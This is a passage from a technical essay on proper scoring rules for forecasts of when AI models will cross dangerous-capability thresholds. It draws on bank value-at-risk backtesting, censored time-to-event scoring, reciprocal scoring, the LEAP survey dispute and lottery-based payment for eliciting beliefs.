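An institute can make a score harsher on the errors it cares about and keep it proper, as long as it weights dates or probabilities instead of adding fines. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, study a general form for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a crossing will happen in the next four months. If the evaluator reports probability $x$, the penalties are

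$$\int_x^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt \ \text{ if it happens,} \qquad \int_0^x t\,w(t)\,dt \ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

The function $w(t)$ sets how much weight the penalty gives to each probability $t$. If an evaluator believes the probability is $p$ and reports $x$, the expected penalty changes with $x$ at a rate of $(x-p)\,w(x)$. Wherever the weight is positive, this rate is negative for $x$ below $p$ and positive for $x$ above it, so reporting $p$ still minimises the expected penalty. Setting $w(t)=1$ for all $t$ gives half the Brier score.

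The weights make sense if $t$ is read as the probability at which somebody would act. A developer for whom a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act once the probability passes 10%. It cares a lot whether the true figure is 5% or 20%, and hardly at all whether it is 60% or 90%. Merkle and Steyvers' formula allows the weights $w(t) = 90(1-t)^8$, which give a penalty of $9(1-x)^{10}$ for a stated probability $x$ when the crossing happens. The largest possible penalty is 9 for a missed crossing and 1 for a false alarm. If the crossing happens, saying 20% instead of 5% lowers the penalty from 5.4 to 1.0, while saying 90% instead of 60% lowers it by less than 0.001.

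That last figure also points to a risk that the rule is what Merkle and Steyvers call "practically non-strict", meaning that very different forecasts receive almost the same score. Such a rule is technically proper, but it gives an evaluator almost no reason to think hard about whether the probability is 60% or 90%.

Weighting can change the rankings a great deal. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events. The person who ranked first under a rule that emphasised high probabilities ranked only sixth under the Brier score. Hu and Kash (2025) explain in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* that every proper rule ranks a perfect forecast first, but two proper rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better.

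In a larger comparison, the average forecast beat 519 of 624 individuals under the Brier score, but only 333 under a rule that treated a missed event as roughly nine times as bad as a false alarm. The average was good at predicting that nothing would change, and it scored very poorly under the second rule when something did. A threshold crossing is such a change, so an institute that pools probabilities should check how the pooled forecasts have performed under an asymmetric score before relying on them for early warnings. Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend that rule, which barely distinguishes between forecasts above 70%.

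The rarity of crossings is another reason to score asymmetrically. If crossings happen in 5% of quarters, an evaluator who answers "5%" every quarter tells the developer nothing new but has an expected Brier score of only 0.0475, which looks excellent. Kiefer reports that Winkler argued in 1994 that the expected score for short-range weather forecasts should be worst at the event's long-run frequency instead of at 50%. Under a rule like that, an evaluator who always answers "5%" would get the worst expected score, and could improve on it only by having grounds to give a different probability.

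For a full distribution of dates, the institute can weight the Brier scores that make up the CRPS:

$$\int w(x)\,\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

Suppose the running example's probabilities are correct. One evaluator rules out the first four months and moves the probability for those months to the end of month 4. Another makes the same mistake with months 10 to 15, moving their probability to the end of month 15. With equal weights, these errors add about 0.05 and 0.10 to the expected score, so the first evaluator looks better. If the institute gives the first four months nine times the weight, the errors add 0.48 and 0.10, and the second evaluator looks much better. Neither evaluator would have expected a better score from reporting something they didn't believe.

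### Value-at-risk at banks

Banks have reported quantiles under an asymmetric penalty since the 1990s, probably the longest real trial of the idea. A bank's value-at-risk is the trading loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors multiply the bank's own risk figures to decide how much capital it must hold, so a high estimate is expensive. If the estimate is too low, losses exceed it too often, and supervisors raise the multiplier.

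The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the rule for international banks. The Committee's *Internal models approach* contains the version now in force.

| Breaches in 250 trading days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow (now amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
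| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The table counts a small breach the same as a large one. It can also penalise a bank for bad luck, since a bank with a perfectly accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more breaches in a year. The 1996 rule therefore lets a bank in the yellow zone avoid the increase if it can show that its model is sound. The table can also miss an inaccurate model, since a bank whose losses exceed its estimate on 3% of days has a 12.8% chance of staying in the green zone.

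Banks were very cautious in calm periods. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks had 16 breaches in 3,640 daily results, compared with about 36 expected. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found two breaches in 7,354 days at the six largest Canadian banks, compared with 74 expected. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

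Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggested the supervisors' asymmetric penalties as one cause of the banks' caution. The multipliers alone seem too weak to explain so much of it. If breaches are independent, a bank with an accurate model has an expected multiplier of about 3.05 under the 1996 rule. Avoiding every breach would lower this to 3.00 and save the bank less than 2% of its capital charge, which would hardly justify overstating its risk by 19%. Banks may have feared other consequences more, since a supervisor can also investigate a bank or forbid it to use its model. Breaches also come in clusters, which makes a very bad year more likely than this calculation assumes.

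Another, less strategic explanation is that banks counted fees in their daily profits but left them out of value-at-risk. If a bank earns $2 million a day in fees and reports a value-at-risk of $10 million, it records a breach only when it loses more than $12 million on trading. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models on profits that included fees and trading during the day, and that this could lead supervisors to accept faulty models. The current rule excludes fees from these profits.

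Banks also added up risks that partly cancel. If two independent trading desks have bell-shaped results and values-at-risk of $3 million and $4 million, the combined figure is $5 million, but adding them gives $7 million. Berkowitz and O'Brien note that regulators required simple addition across major categories of risk, and that several of the most cautious banks also used it extensively within categories. A student thesis by Lin and Qin, *Do banks underestimate VaR diversification?*, found that Canadian banks underestimated this cancelling between 1999 and 2006, but found no evidence that US banks did.

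The banks' caution gave little protection when conditions changed. Fourteen of the 16 breaches in Berkowitz and O'Brien's data came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, and some of the losses were several times the bank's value-at-risk. A simple statistical model based only on each bank's past profits and losses did at least as well. Its estimates were lower on average and its breach rate was about the intended 1%, but its worst misses were no larger overall. It needed a smaller margin because it reacted faster when markets became volatile.

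The same thing happened on a larger scale in the financial crisis. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) studied five large US banks from the early 2000s. Before June 2007, the banks' estimates were roughly twice the true 1% quantile, and they had almost no breaches. During the crisis, every bank had significantly too many. Over the whole period, the breach rates of all but one bank were statistically consistent with 1%, so a supervisor who looked only at the overall rate would have judged most of them calibrated. Canadian banks' estimates also stopped being cautious. *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, a student project by Chen and Zheng, counted 47 breaches at the five biggest banks during the crisis, compared with 43 expected.

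Penalties can also push estimates the other way. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) summarises research by Begley and colleagues, who linked banks' under-reporting of risk to their wish to save capital and found that under-reporting increased when the financial system was under stress. A bank short of capital benefits immediately from a low estimate, while the higher multiplier comes later, if at all.

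An AI regulator couldn't copy the Basel rule even if it had worked better. A bank supervisor sees 250 results a year and expects 2.5 breaches from an accurate model. An AI regulator would need 25 resolved questions to expect 2.5 crossings before evaluators' 10% quantiles. Crossings can also cluster, as bank breaches do.

### Deliberately cautious estimates

Public weather forecasts show a similar bias. Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 14 months of The Weather Channel's rain forecasts with the actual weather. Overall, the forecasts overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September, although short-range probabilities between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. A forecaster might prefer this error, since people caught in unexpected rain are angrier than people who carried an umbrella they didn't need. But Bickel and Kim thought the company's forecasting procedure could explain the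 errors at low probabilities, so the bias doesn't prove that the company was deliberately cautious.

Some evaluators will want to deliberately report dates earlier than their honest estimates, and they have a reasonable case. Developers may treat any date as a deadline and ignore the probability attached to it. Evaluators' ranges also tend to be too narrow, so an honest 10% quantile is often too late, and an earlier date would partly correct for this. Excessive caution also does little harm in the running example, where being ready today has an expected loss of 10, compared with 9 for being ready on the best date.

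Being ready today adds little to the expected loss in that example only because the evaluator knows so little. If the evaluator is sure that the crossing will come between months 8 and 12, the best date is 8.4 months, with an expected loss of 1.8, while being ready today still has an expected loss of 10. The more an evaluator knows, the more the developer loses when the evaluator gives a safe answer instead of reporting that knowledge.

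Users also can't tell caution from belief, so they may correct for the same risk twice. Suppose the institute asks for a median, and the evaluator says 2 months instead of 10 to be safe. A developer who takes 2 months as the midpoint of a belief that starts today will put the 10% quantile at 0.4 months, or 12 days. In the running example, this raises the expected loss only from 9 to about 9.6. The opposite mistake is much more dangerous. A developer who has learned that evaluators exaggerate may receive an honest 10% quantile of 2 months and plan for month 10, which raises the expected loss to 25.

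Cautious estimates also make evaluators' track records harder to interpret. Berkowitz and O'Brien conclude that the banks' cautious figures meant more capital to cover losses but were "less useful as a measure of actual portfolio risk". Likewise, if almost no thresholds are crossed before evaluators' 10% quantiles, a regulator can't tell whether the evaluators were being cautious or made a mistake. An analyst can use past errors to widen ranges that are too narrow, but only if the evaluators haven't already privately adjusted their estimates by an unknown amount.

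The case for shading is strongest when the evaluator can give only one number and has no say in what the developer does with it. An institute can avoid this situation by asking for a recommendation as well as an estimate. OpenAI separated the two when it classified GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution. An evaluator can do the same by writing, "My 10% quantile is 2 months, but I would have the safeguards ready in 1 month." The institute should score only the quantile.

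## Scoring when the crossing has not happened or cannot be observed

Every score described so far needs a crossing date. Suppose an institute asks about many thresholds and reviews the forecasts after 12 months. It will have dates for some thresholds, but for the rest it will know only that the crossing had not happened by month 12, which statisticians call right-censoring. If the institute scores only the thresholds with dates, it rewards evaluators for giving dates that are too early, because those are the thresholds that models crossed early.

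### The bias from scoring only crossings

In the running example's 20-month window, the crossing has a 60% chance of happening before the review. If the institute drops the question when the crossing hasn't happened by then, the evaluator gets the best expected score by answering as if it were certain to happen within the year.

| Quantile | Honest report (months) | Best report if only crossings count | Share of scored crossings that precede the honest report |
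|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 83% |
| 90% | 18 | 10.8 | 100% |

A forecaster whose true median is 10 months has an expected pinball loss of 2.17 on the scored questions if they report it, compared with 1.5 if they report 6 months.

The last column shows that the same mistake distorts calibration checks. The evaluator is perfectly calibrated, but the institute would conclude that the warnings come too late. To check the 10% quantiles fairly, the institute should take every question whose 10% quantile fell before the review, whether or not a model has crossed the threshold, and calculate the share in which the crossing came before that quantile. In the example, this gives the correct share, 10%.

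### Stopping the clock at the review

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, give a remedy. If the crossing hasn't happened by the review date $c$, the institute scores the question as if it happened on that date. It also moves any report later than $c$ back to $c$:

$$L_{p,c}(q,y) = L_p\bigl(\min(q,c),\,\min(y,c)\bigr).$$

This is the pinball loss with every date after month 12, reported or actual, counted as month 12. With the review at month 12, an honest 10% quantile of 2 months has an expected loss of 0.74, and a report of 5 months has an expected loss of 0.965. With every crossing date known, the figures were 0.90 and 1.125. The gap is 0.225 in both cases, so the evaluator has just as much reason to be honest. The difference between the two reports' losses is also the same on each question, whether it is scored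 at month 12 or after the crossing. For example, the later report's loss is lower by 0.3 whether the crossing is in month 12 or month 19. For comparing 10% quantiles that fall within the year, the institute learns as much at month 12 as it would by waiting for the last crossing.

A score that treats every crossing after month 12 as a crossing in month 12 must also treat every reported quantile above 12 months as 12 months. Otherwise, an evaluator whose honest 90% quantile is 18 months could cut their expected loss from 0.96 to 0.36 by reporting 12 months.

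With both moved, every 90% quantile beyond month 12 has the same expected loss of 0.36, so the institute can't learn anything about the late end of the forecast until a later review. Ranges work the same way. The honest 80% range of 2 to 18 months counts as 2 to 12, and its expected interval score is 11 instead of 18.

For a full distribution, the institute can use the threshold-weighted CRPS and count only the dates before the review. It can also use a version of the logarithmic score based on the forecast density at the crossing date if the crossing has happened, and on the forecast probability of no crossing by the review if it hasn't. The evaluator in the running example gave a 40% chance of no crossing by the review, so the penalty if the threshold remains uncrossed is $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$.

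No similar fix exists for the mean. Suppose a second evaluator agrees with the first about the next 12 months but thinks that a crossing after that would certainly come by month 14. The first evaluator's mean is 10 months and the second's is 8.8. Both assign the same probabilities to everything that could be observed by the review, so any report has the same expected score for both. No score can therefore make 10 the best report for one evaluator and 8.8 the best for the other. Both evaluators have a median of 10 months, so the problem doesn't arise for medians. An institute that expects to review its questions before they have all resolved therefore has a strong reason to ask for quantiles instead of an expected date.

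### A test with known answers

Taggart and colleagues checked the method on 10,000 simulated product failures. Each lifetime was the sum of three random parts that averaged 3, 2 and 1 months. One forecaster knew only how lifetimes vary in general, a second knew the first part of each lifetime, and a third knew the first two parts. All three made the best possible use of what they knew. Two more forecasters also knew the first two parts but misjudged the last: one expected it to average half a month, and the other expected three months. A sound score should rank the third forecaster first.

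| Forecaster | CRPS, only failures by month 4 | Corrected CRPS, review at month 6 | Corrected CRPS, review at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows two parts | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Knows two parts, predicts too early | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Knows two parts, predicts too late | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |
| Knows one part | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Knows only the general pattern | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |

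Lower scores are better. About 21% of the products had failed by month 4, and scoring only those products gave the best score to the forecaster whose predicted failure times were too early. The corrected score ranked the right forecaster first at both reviews.

The survival-CRPS, a score from earlier medical research, also failed. It scores the whole distribution when the event has happened, but only the part before the review when it hasn't. Putting probability on late dates can therefore only raise the penalty, so the score favours forecasts that are too early.

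Even with a sound score, the review date can change which forecaster scores better. At month 6, the forecaster who predicted too late beat the one who knew a single part, but at month 12 the order was reversed. An early review can also make forecasters hard to tell apart. At month 6, the two least informed forecasters both had 90% quantiles beyond the review in about 97% of cases. 10,000 cases were too few to show which was better, and it took 500,000 to do so.

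The method also worked on real river forecasts, although in more than 81% of 665 forecasting rounds the water didn't reach the minor flood level within the seven-day forecast period. One of two forecasting systems still scored significantly better, with an average penalty of 3.3 hours against 3.7. An AI institute will have far fewer questions, so it should expect much weaker evidence from a single review.

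### Crossings that never come and questions that close early

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that no model will ever cross the threshold, and that if one does, the crossing is equally likely at any time in the next 20 months. The 10% quantile is 2.7 months and the median is 13.3 months, but there is no 90% quantile, because the probability of a crossing never rises above 75%. The evaluator can answer "never" for that quantile, and at a 12-month review the institute treats "never" like any other date after month 12.

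The 25% probability that a crossing never comes can't be scored, since nobody will ever be able to observe that. The institute can instead ask for the probability of a crossing before 2040, a question that will have an answer.

All this assumes that the institute fixed the review date in advance. Questions can also close unexpectedly, for example because the testers lose access to a model or the developer redefines the threshold. If a model has already crossed the threshold, the institute then doesn't know when the question would otherwise have closed, so it can't move late reports to that date. One option is Portnoy's 2003 method, which counts an unresolved question partly as a crossing on the closing date and partly as a crossing at some very late date. If a question in the running example closed at month 8, the right split for scoring the median would be one sixth at month 8 and five sixths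 at the late date. But this split depends on the true probability of a crossing by month 8, which is what the institute wants the evaluators to estimate. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) proves that the method is proper only if the split is correct. A 10% quantile is easier to score, because any split works when the question stays open past the true 10% quantile.

The logarithmic score is easier to use here if an institute collects full distributions, because it requires the closing date only for unresolved questions. Several popular measures from medical statistics, including the integrated Brier score, aren't proper for this kind of data, so an institute should check any measure from that field before using it.

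These methods also assume that the closing date is unrelated to how near the crossing is. If a developer cut off outside testers just before the crossing in half of all cases, only about 5% of crossings would seem to come before honest 10% quantiles, and honest evaluators would seem to have forecast crossings too early. Setting a fixed review date in the question doesn't solve this, because the testers would still have no result to report. The institute could require the developer to keep giving access until the review.

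### Predicting other forecasters

Some crossing dates will be known too late to be useful, or never known at all. For example, a regulator might want to know when a model would have crossed a threshold if the developer hadn't paused training. If the developer paused because of an evaluator's warning, the pause also made it impossible to observe the date that would have tested that warning.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. The organiser can calculate the scores as soon as everybody has answered. For a capability threshold, two panels could each predict the other's median estimate of the 10% quantile of the crossing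 date.

This can reward honesty because a forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth can best match that group's answer by doing the same. But forecasters can also settle on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who share a prize only if they all give the same number of future pandemic deaths. They could agree on 0 without any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does serious modelling, and that anyone who does it reaches the same figure, only 500 million remains stable.

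A more general version of the argument lets forecasters have different evidence but assumes they have no shared starting point, which is unrealistic for AI. Suppose everyone has read a published forecast of 10 months, and one evaluator has equally reliable private evidence that points to month 4. If these beliefs are bell-shaped, the evaluator's honest estimate is 7 months. But the evaluator expects the others, who have also read the forecast, to report dates closer to 10. If everyone cares equally about being right and about matching the others, and both penalties grow with the square of the error, this evaluator does best by reporting 8 months. If they care only about matching, honest reports are no longer stable and everyone can safely repeat the published 10 months, so a developer who wants early warnings would lose the evaluators' private evidence.

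Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If one team finds a piece of evidence and each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. With a team of 12, it is 28%. Confidential results from a developer's training run might never reach the other team.

### Two trials of reciprocal scoring

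The first trial tested whether people forecast as well when scored against other people's forecasts as when scored against actual outcomes. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people recruited online for five quantiles for each of ten quantities that would be known on 30 June, such as Covid cases in India, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly divided the 1,284 participants in the final sample into three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for being closest to the actual outcomes, and another for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, they drew the winners by lot.

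| Group | Participants | Error of medians | Error of all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes by lot | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

These are the typical participant's errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better. The group scored against superforecasters and the group scored against outcomes had practically equal errors on medians ($p = 0.40$), and both beat the control group. On all five quantiles, the group scored against superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored against outcomes ($p = 0.03$).

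The second comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers measured the squared distance from each quantile to the outcome. A forecaster gets the best expected score under that rule by giving their mean for all five quantiles, which penalises honest uncertainty. The typical range from lowest to highest quantile was wider under reciprocal scoring on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, the reciprocal scoring group may have given better quantiles despite its worse score. The trial is therefore good evidence about medians but provides little evidence about 10% quantiles.

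The second trial used questions that nobody could resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year, both under current policies and under 13 alternatives, such as a national mask mandate. They worked for two weeks, first alone and then with their team, and earned a bonus for being close to the other team's median. The organisers told them to assume that each policy started immediately, so that their estimates would reflect the policy's effect. Otherwise, a forecaster might have reasoned that the government would impose a mandate only if deaths were already high, and predicted more deaths with the mandate than without it. A question about halting AI training needs a similar instruction, since a regulator is most likely to order a halt when models are already close to the threshold.

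The teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved had a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. The teams had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several studies found only weak evidence for such orders, although the one in the question was stricter than most real ones.

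Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference at about 15%.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score a person's answer by comparing it with other people's. The simplest version pays two people more the closer their answers are. According to Karger and colleagues, Waggoner and Chen showed in 2014 that this draws out what both people know and know that they both know. It gives them no reason to reveal anything else.

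Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, tries to protect minority views. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts how many others will choose each answer. An answer then earns

$$\ln\frac{\text{share who gave it}}{\text{share that people predicted}},$$

and each person earns more for accurate predictions. Suppose evaluators say whether today's model has already crossed a threshold. If 30% say "yes" and everyone had predicted 20%, each "yes" earns $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ and each "no" earns $\ln(0.7/0.8) \approx -0.13$, even though "no" is the majority view. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes "yes" will usually expect more "yes" answers than other people do, and so expects "yes" to be surprisingly common.

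A later method, choice-matching, pays people partly according to how well those who chose the same answer predicted everyone's choices. Anyone who lies about their own view therefore ties part of their pay to the predictions of people they disagree with.

In experiments, the Bayesian truth serum has made people answer online surveys more honestly. But its theory assumes many respondents who share the same starting belief, and most institutes can find at most a few dozen qualified evaluators. Respondents must also choose from a fixed list of answers, so an institute would have to divide the possible crossing dates into ranges and could not elicit quantiles directly.

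### When everyone makes the same mistake

None of these methods can detect an error that everyone shares. If two panels extend the same misleading trend and both give a 10% quantile of 12 months, they get perfect reciprocal scores even if a model crosses the threshold next week. Panels of AI evaluators built on the same model would be especially likely to match each other.

The Covid teams made such an error. Their median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000, which was within their 90% range. They did worse on 2021. For that year they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 by 29 September. The strong agreement between the teams on policies did not reveal this error.

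Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that agreement between forecasters is only a "silver standard" and argue for trusting it where checks against facts support it. They suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, and using questions that resolve soon to test whether people who predict each other well also predict events well. An institute could ask forecasters to predict both benchmark scores six months ahead and each other's forecasts of those scores before it used reciprocal scoring for a crossing date in the 2030s. They also reply that forecasters with excellent records are less likely to share a bias, and that an organiser can discourage collusion and laziness by keeping team members anonymous, using more than two teams and having judges grade the forecasters' written reasons.

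The replies about collusion and laziness are convincing, but neither causes shared error. The Covid forecasters were diligent and had excellent records. Short-range checks help more, although they can't expose a mistake that matters only after several years, such as a false belief about when a trend will end. Reciprocal scoring is a reasonable way to get people to work on a question that has no answer, but it doesn't give a regulator a measure of calibration.

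### The dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Another way to resolve a vague question is to ask a panel later what happened. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute did this in a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each description as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

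The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then separated three questions that the survey and its report had confused. Take an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, this expert thinks the panel has a 90% chance of saying so, and if it isn't, a 20% chance of saying so anyway. The probability that the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" is then

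$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 36\%.$$

The share of panelists who choose "rapid" is different again. Suppose the expert expects that share to be 90% in a rapid world and 20% otherwise. The institute scored the answers by squared error, so the best report was the mean, 36%. Under absolute error, the best report would have been the median, 20%, though the expert's belief about AI is the same in every case.

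Few people would work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question. Nobody can now tell which of the three questions the 23% is an answer to.

The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design, arguing that without a panel nobody could score the forecasts in 2030. Ezra Karger, who had led the work on reciprocal scoring, said that even if a panelist will say "rapid" whatever happens, the institute can still ask them what the others will say and reward an accurate answer. titotal replied that one number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel, since someone who thinks the panelists will answer at random could give the same figure as someone who trusts them completely.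 Karger also said the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, which titotal didn't dispute.

The same confusion would be more serious for a dangerous-capability threshold, because the probabilities that matter are often small. Suppose an evaluator sees a 2% chance that a model will cross a threshold this quarter, and expects a panel to be right nine times in ten about whether it has. The chance that the panel announces a crossing is $0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1 \approx 12\%$. If the evaluator reported that figure, a developer who starts emergency work at 10% would start it because of the errors the evaluator expects from the panel.

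titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, and adding questions about what the panel will say, which can be scored. For a threshold, an institute would ask when a model will cross it, when the panel will announce the crossing, and how likely the panel is to be wrong in each direction. It can score the second answer and use the third to check whether the first two agree. The developer should plan around the first.

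## Payment, prizes and effort

An institute can pay evaluators according to their scores, for example with a fixed fee minus $100 for each month of pinball loss. If the scoring rule is proper, evaluators maximize their expected payment by reporting the quantiles they believe. They may report something else if they dislike risk, misunderstand the rule or care more about beating their colleagues. Even an honest evaluator may decide that a better estimate isn't worth the work.

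### Risk aversion and lottery tickets

Kiefer analyses a payment scheme that makes the effect of risk aversion easy to see. The institute asks for a 10% quantile and then draws a random date from the next 20 months. If the drawn date is later than the reported one, the evaluator gets a bet that pays $1,000 if a model crosses the threshold by the drawn date and nothing otherwise. If the drawn date isn't later, they get $100 for certain. An evaluator who maximises expected payment prefers the bet once the chance of a crossing exceeds 10%, so they report their true 10% quantile.

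A risk-averse evaluator needs better odds before giving up a certain $100. If $u(x)$ is the value they place on receiving $x$ dollars, and receiving nothing has a value of zero, their best report is the date $q$ at which

$$F(q) = \frac{u(100)}{u(1000)}.$$

If $u$ is the square root, this is about 32%. In the running example, the evaluator reports 6.3 months instead of 2.

Kiefer fixes this by replacing the $100 with a lottery ticket that has a 10% chance of winning $1,000. Both options now pay $1,000 or nothing, so the evaluator only has to choose the one with the better chance. They should prefer the bet on the crossing when its probability is above 10%, however much they dislike risk.

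A fee minus the pinball loss is less sensitive to risk aversion. In the running example, risk aversion doesn't distort the report, because the losses from early and late crossings both range from $0 to $180 when the report is honest. But it can when there is a long tail of late dates. Suppose an evaluator thinks the crossing is equally likely to come in the first 10 months or between months 10 and 90, with a uniform distribution within each window. The honest 10% quantile is still 2 months, but a very late crossing would cost the evaluator up to $880. If the fee is $1,000 and $u$ is again the square root, the best report is about 2.4 months.

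*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) shows how to turn any loss into a lottery. The institute draws a random number and awards a fixed prize if the evaluator's loss is smaller than that number. For a 10% quantile between 0 and 20 months, the loss $L$ can't exceed 18, so the institute could draw uniformly between 0 and 18. The evaluator's chance of winning is then $1 - L/18$, which they maximise by minimising their expected loss.

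This removes the need to assume that evaluators are indifferent to risk. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that the method still assumes that they have no stake in the outcome itself, and notes a debate about whether people can correctly combine the chances in a two-stage lottery.

### Explaining the incentives can backfire

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether lottery payment produces honest reports in practice. They told students the probability that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report it. The students already knew the probability, so any other number was a false report.

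Each student did this ten times and could win $8. A student who reported probability $q$ for the red urn had a $1-(1-q)^2$ chance of winning if the urn was red and a $1-q^2$ chance if it was blue. Danz and colleagues told every group that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning, but varied how much else the students learned about the payment.

| What students learned | False reports | False reports when the true probability wasn't 50% |
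|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Their own chances after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Their own chances after each round: last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% |

Each group had about 60 students. Half of those who saw no figures were truthful in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those who saw the chances for each report.

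Most of the false reports in the group with full information were closer to 50% than the true probability was. If the true probability is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red but only 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. A student might like the protection against blue, especially since reporting 70% lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. Some students explained that reporting 50% guaranteed them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who made false reports, so ordinary risk aversion doesn't seem to explain them.

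*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the bias towards the centre, but it reanalysed the original data instead of running a new experiment. Lottery payment may still be better than a cash payment based on the same score. Danz and colleagues acknowledge that it did better in earlier comparisons, including Hossain and Okui's experiments in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. But unpaid questions may do about as well as either. In Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon's online comparison, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, methods with better theoretical incentives did not always produce better data than unpaid questions.

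Danz and colleagues asked for probabilities, so their results don't show how much people would distort quantiles. An evaluator asked for a probability might believe the chance of a crossing this quarter is 10% but report 25%, to avoid a very bad result if it happens. The institute could tell evaluators that honest reports pay best and give them the formula only on request. Only one of the 60 students who saw no figures asked for the details. Professional evaluators with a contract are more likely to ask, and they would need worked examples that show the overall chance of winning.

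### Small errors cost almost nothing

Part of the problem is that a small misreport barely affects the expected payment. At $100 per month of pinball loss, an evaluator whose honest 10% quantile is 2 months loses only $2.50 in expectation by reporting 3, and $22.50 by reporting 5. Near the honest quantile $q_p$, the expected extra loss from reporting $q$ is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,f(q_p)\,(q-q_p)^2,$$

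where $f(q_p)$ is the probability density there. Halving the error therefore reduces its cost to a quarter, and the incentive to remove the last few weeks of error almost disappears.

The developer has much more at stake than the evaluator. Suppose it loses $1 million for each month its safeguards are ready early and $9 million for each month they are late, and that it can have them ready on any date. Planning for month 3 instead of month 2 then raises its expected cost by $250,000, which is 100,000 times what the evaluator loses from the same error.

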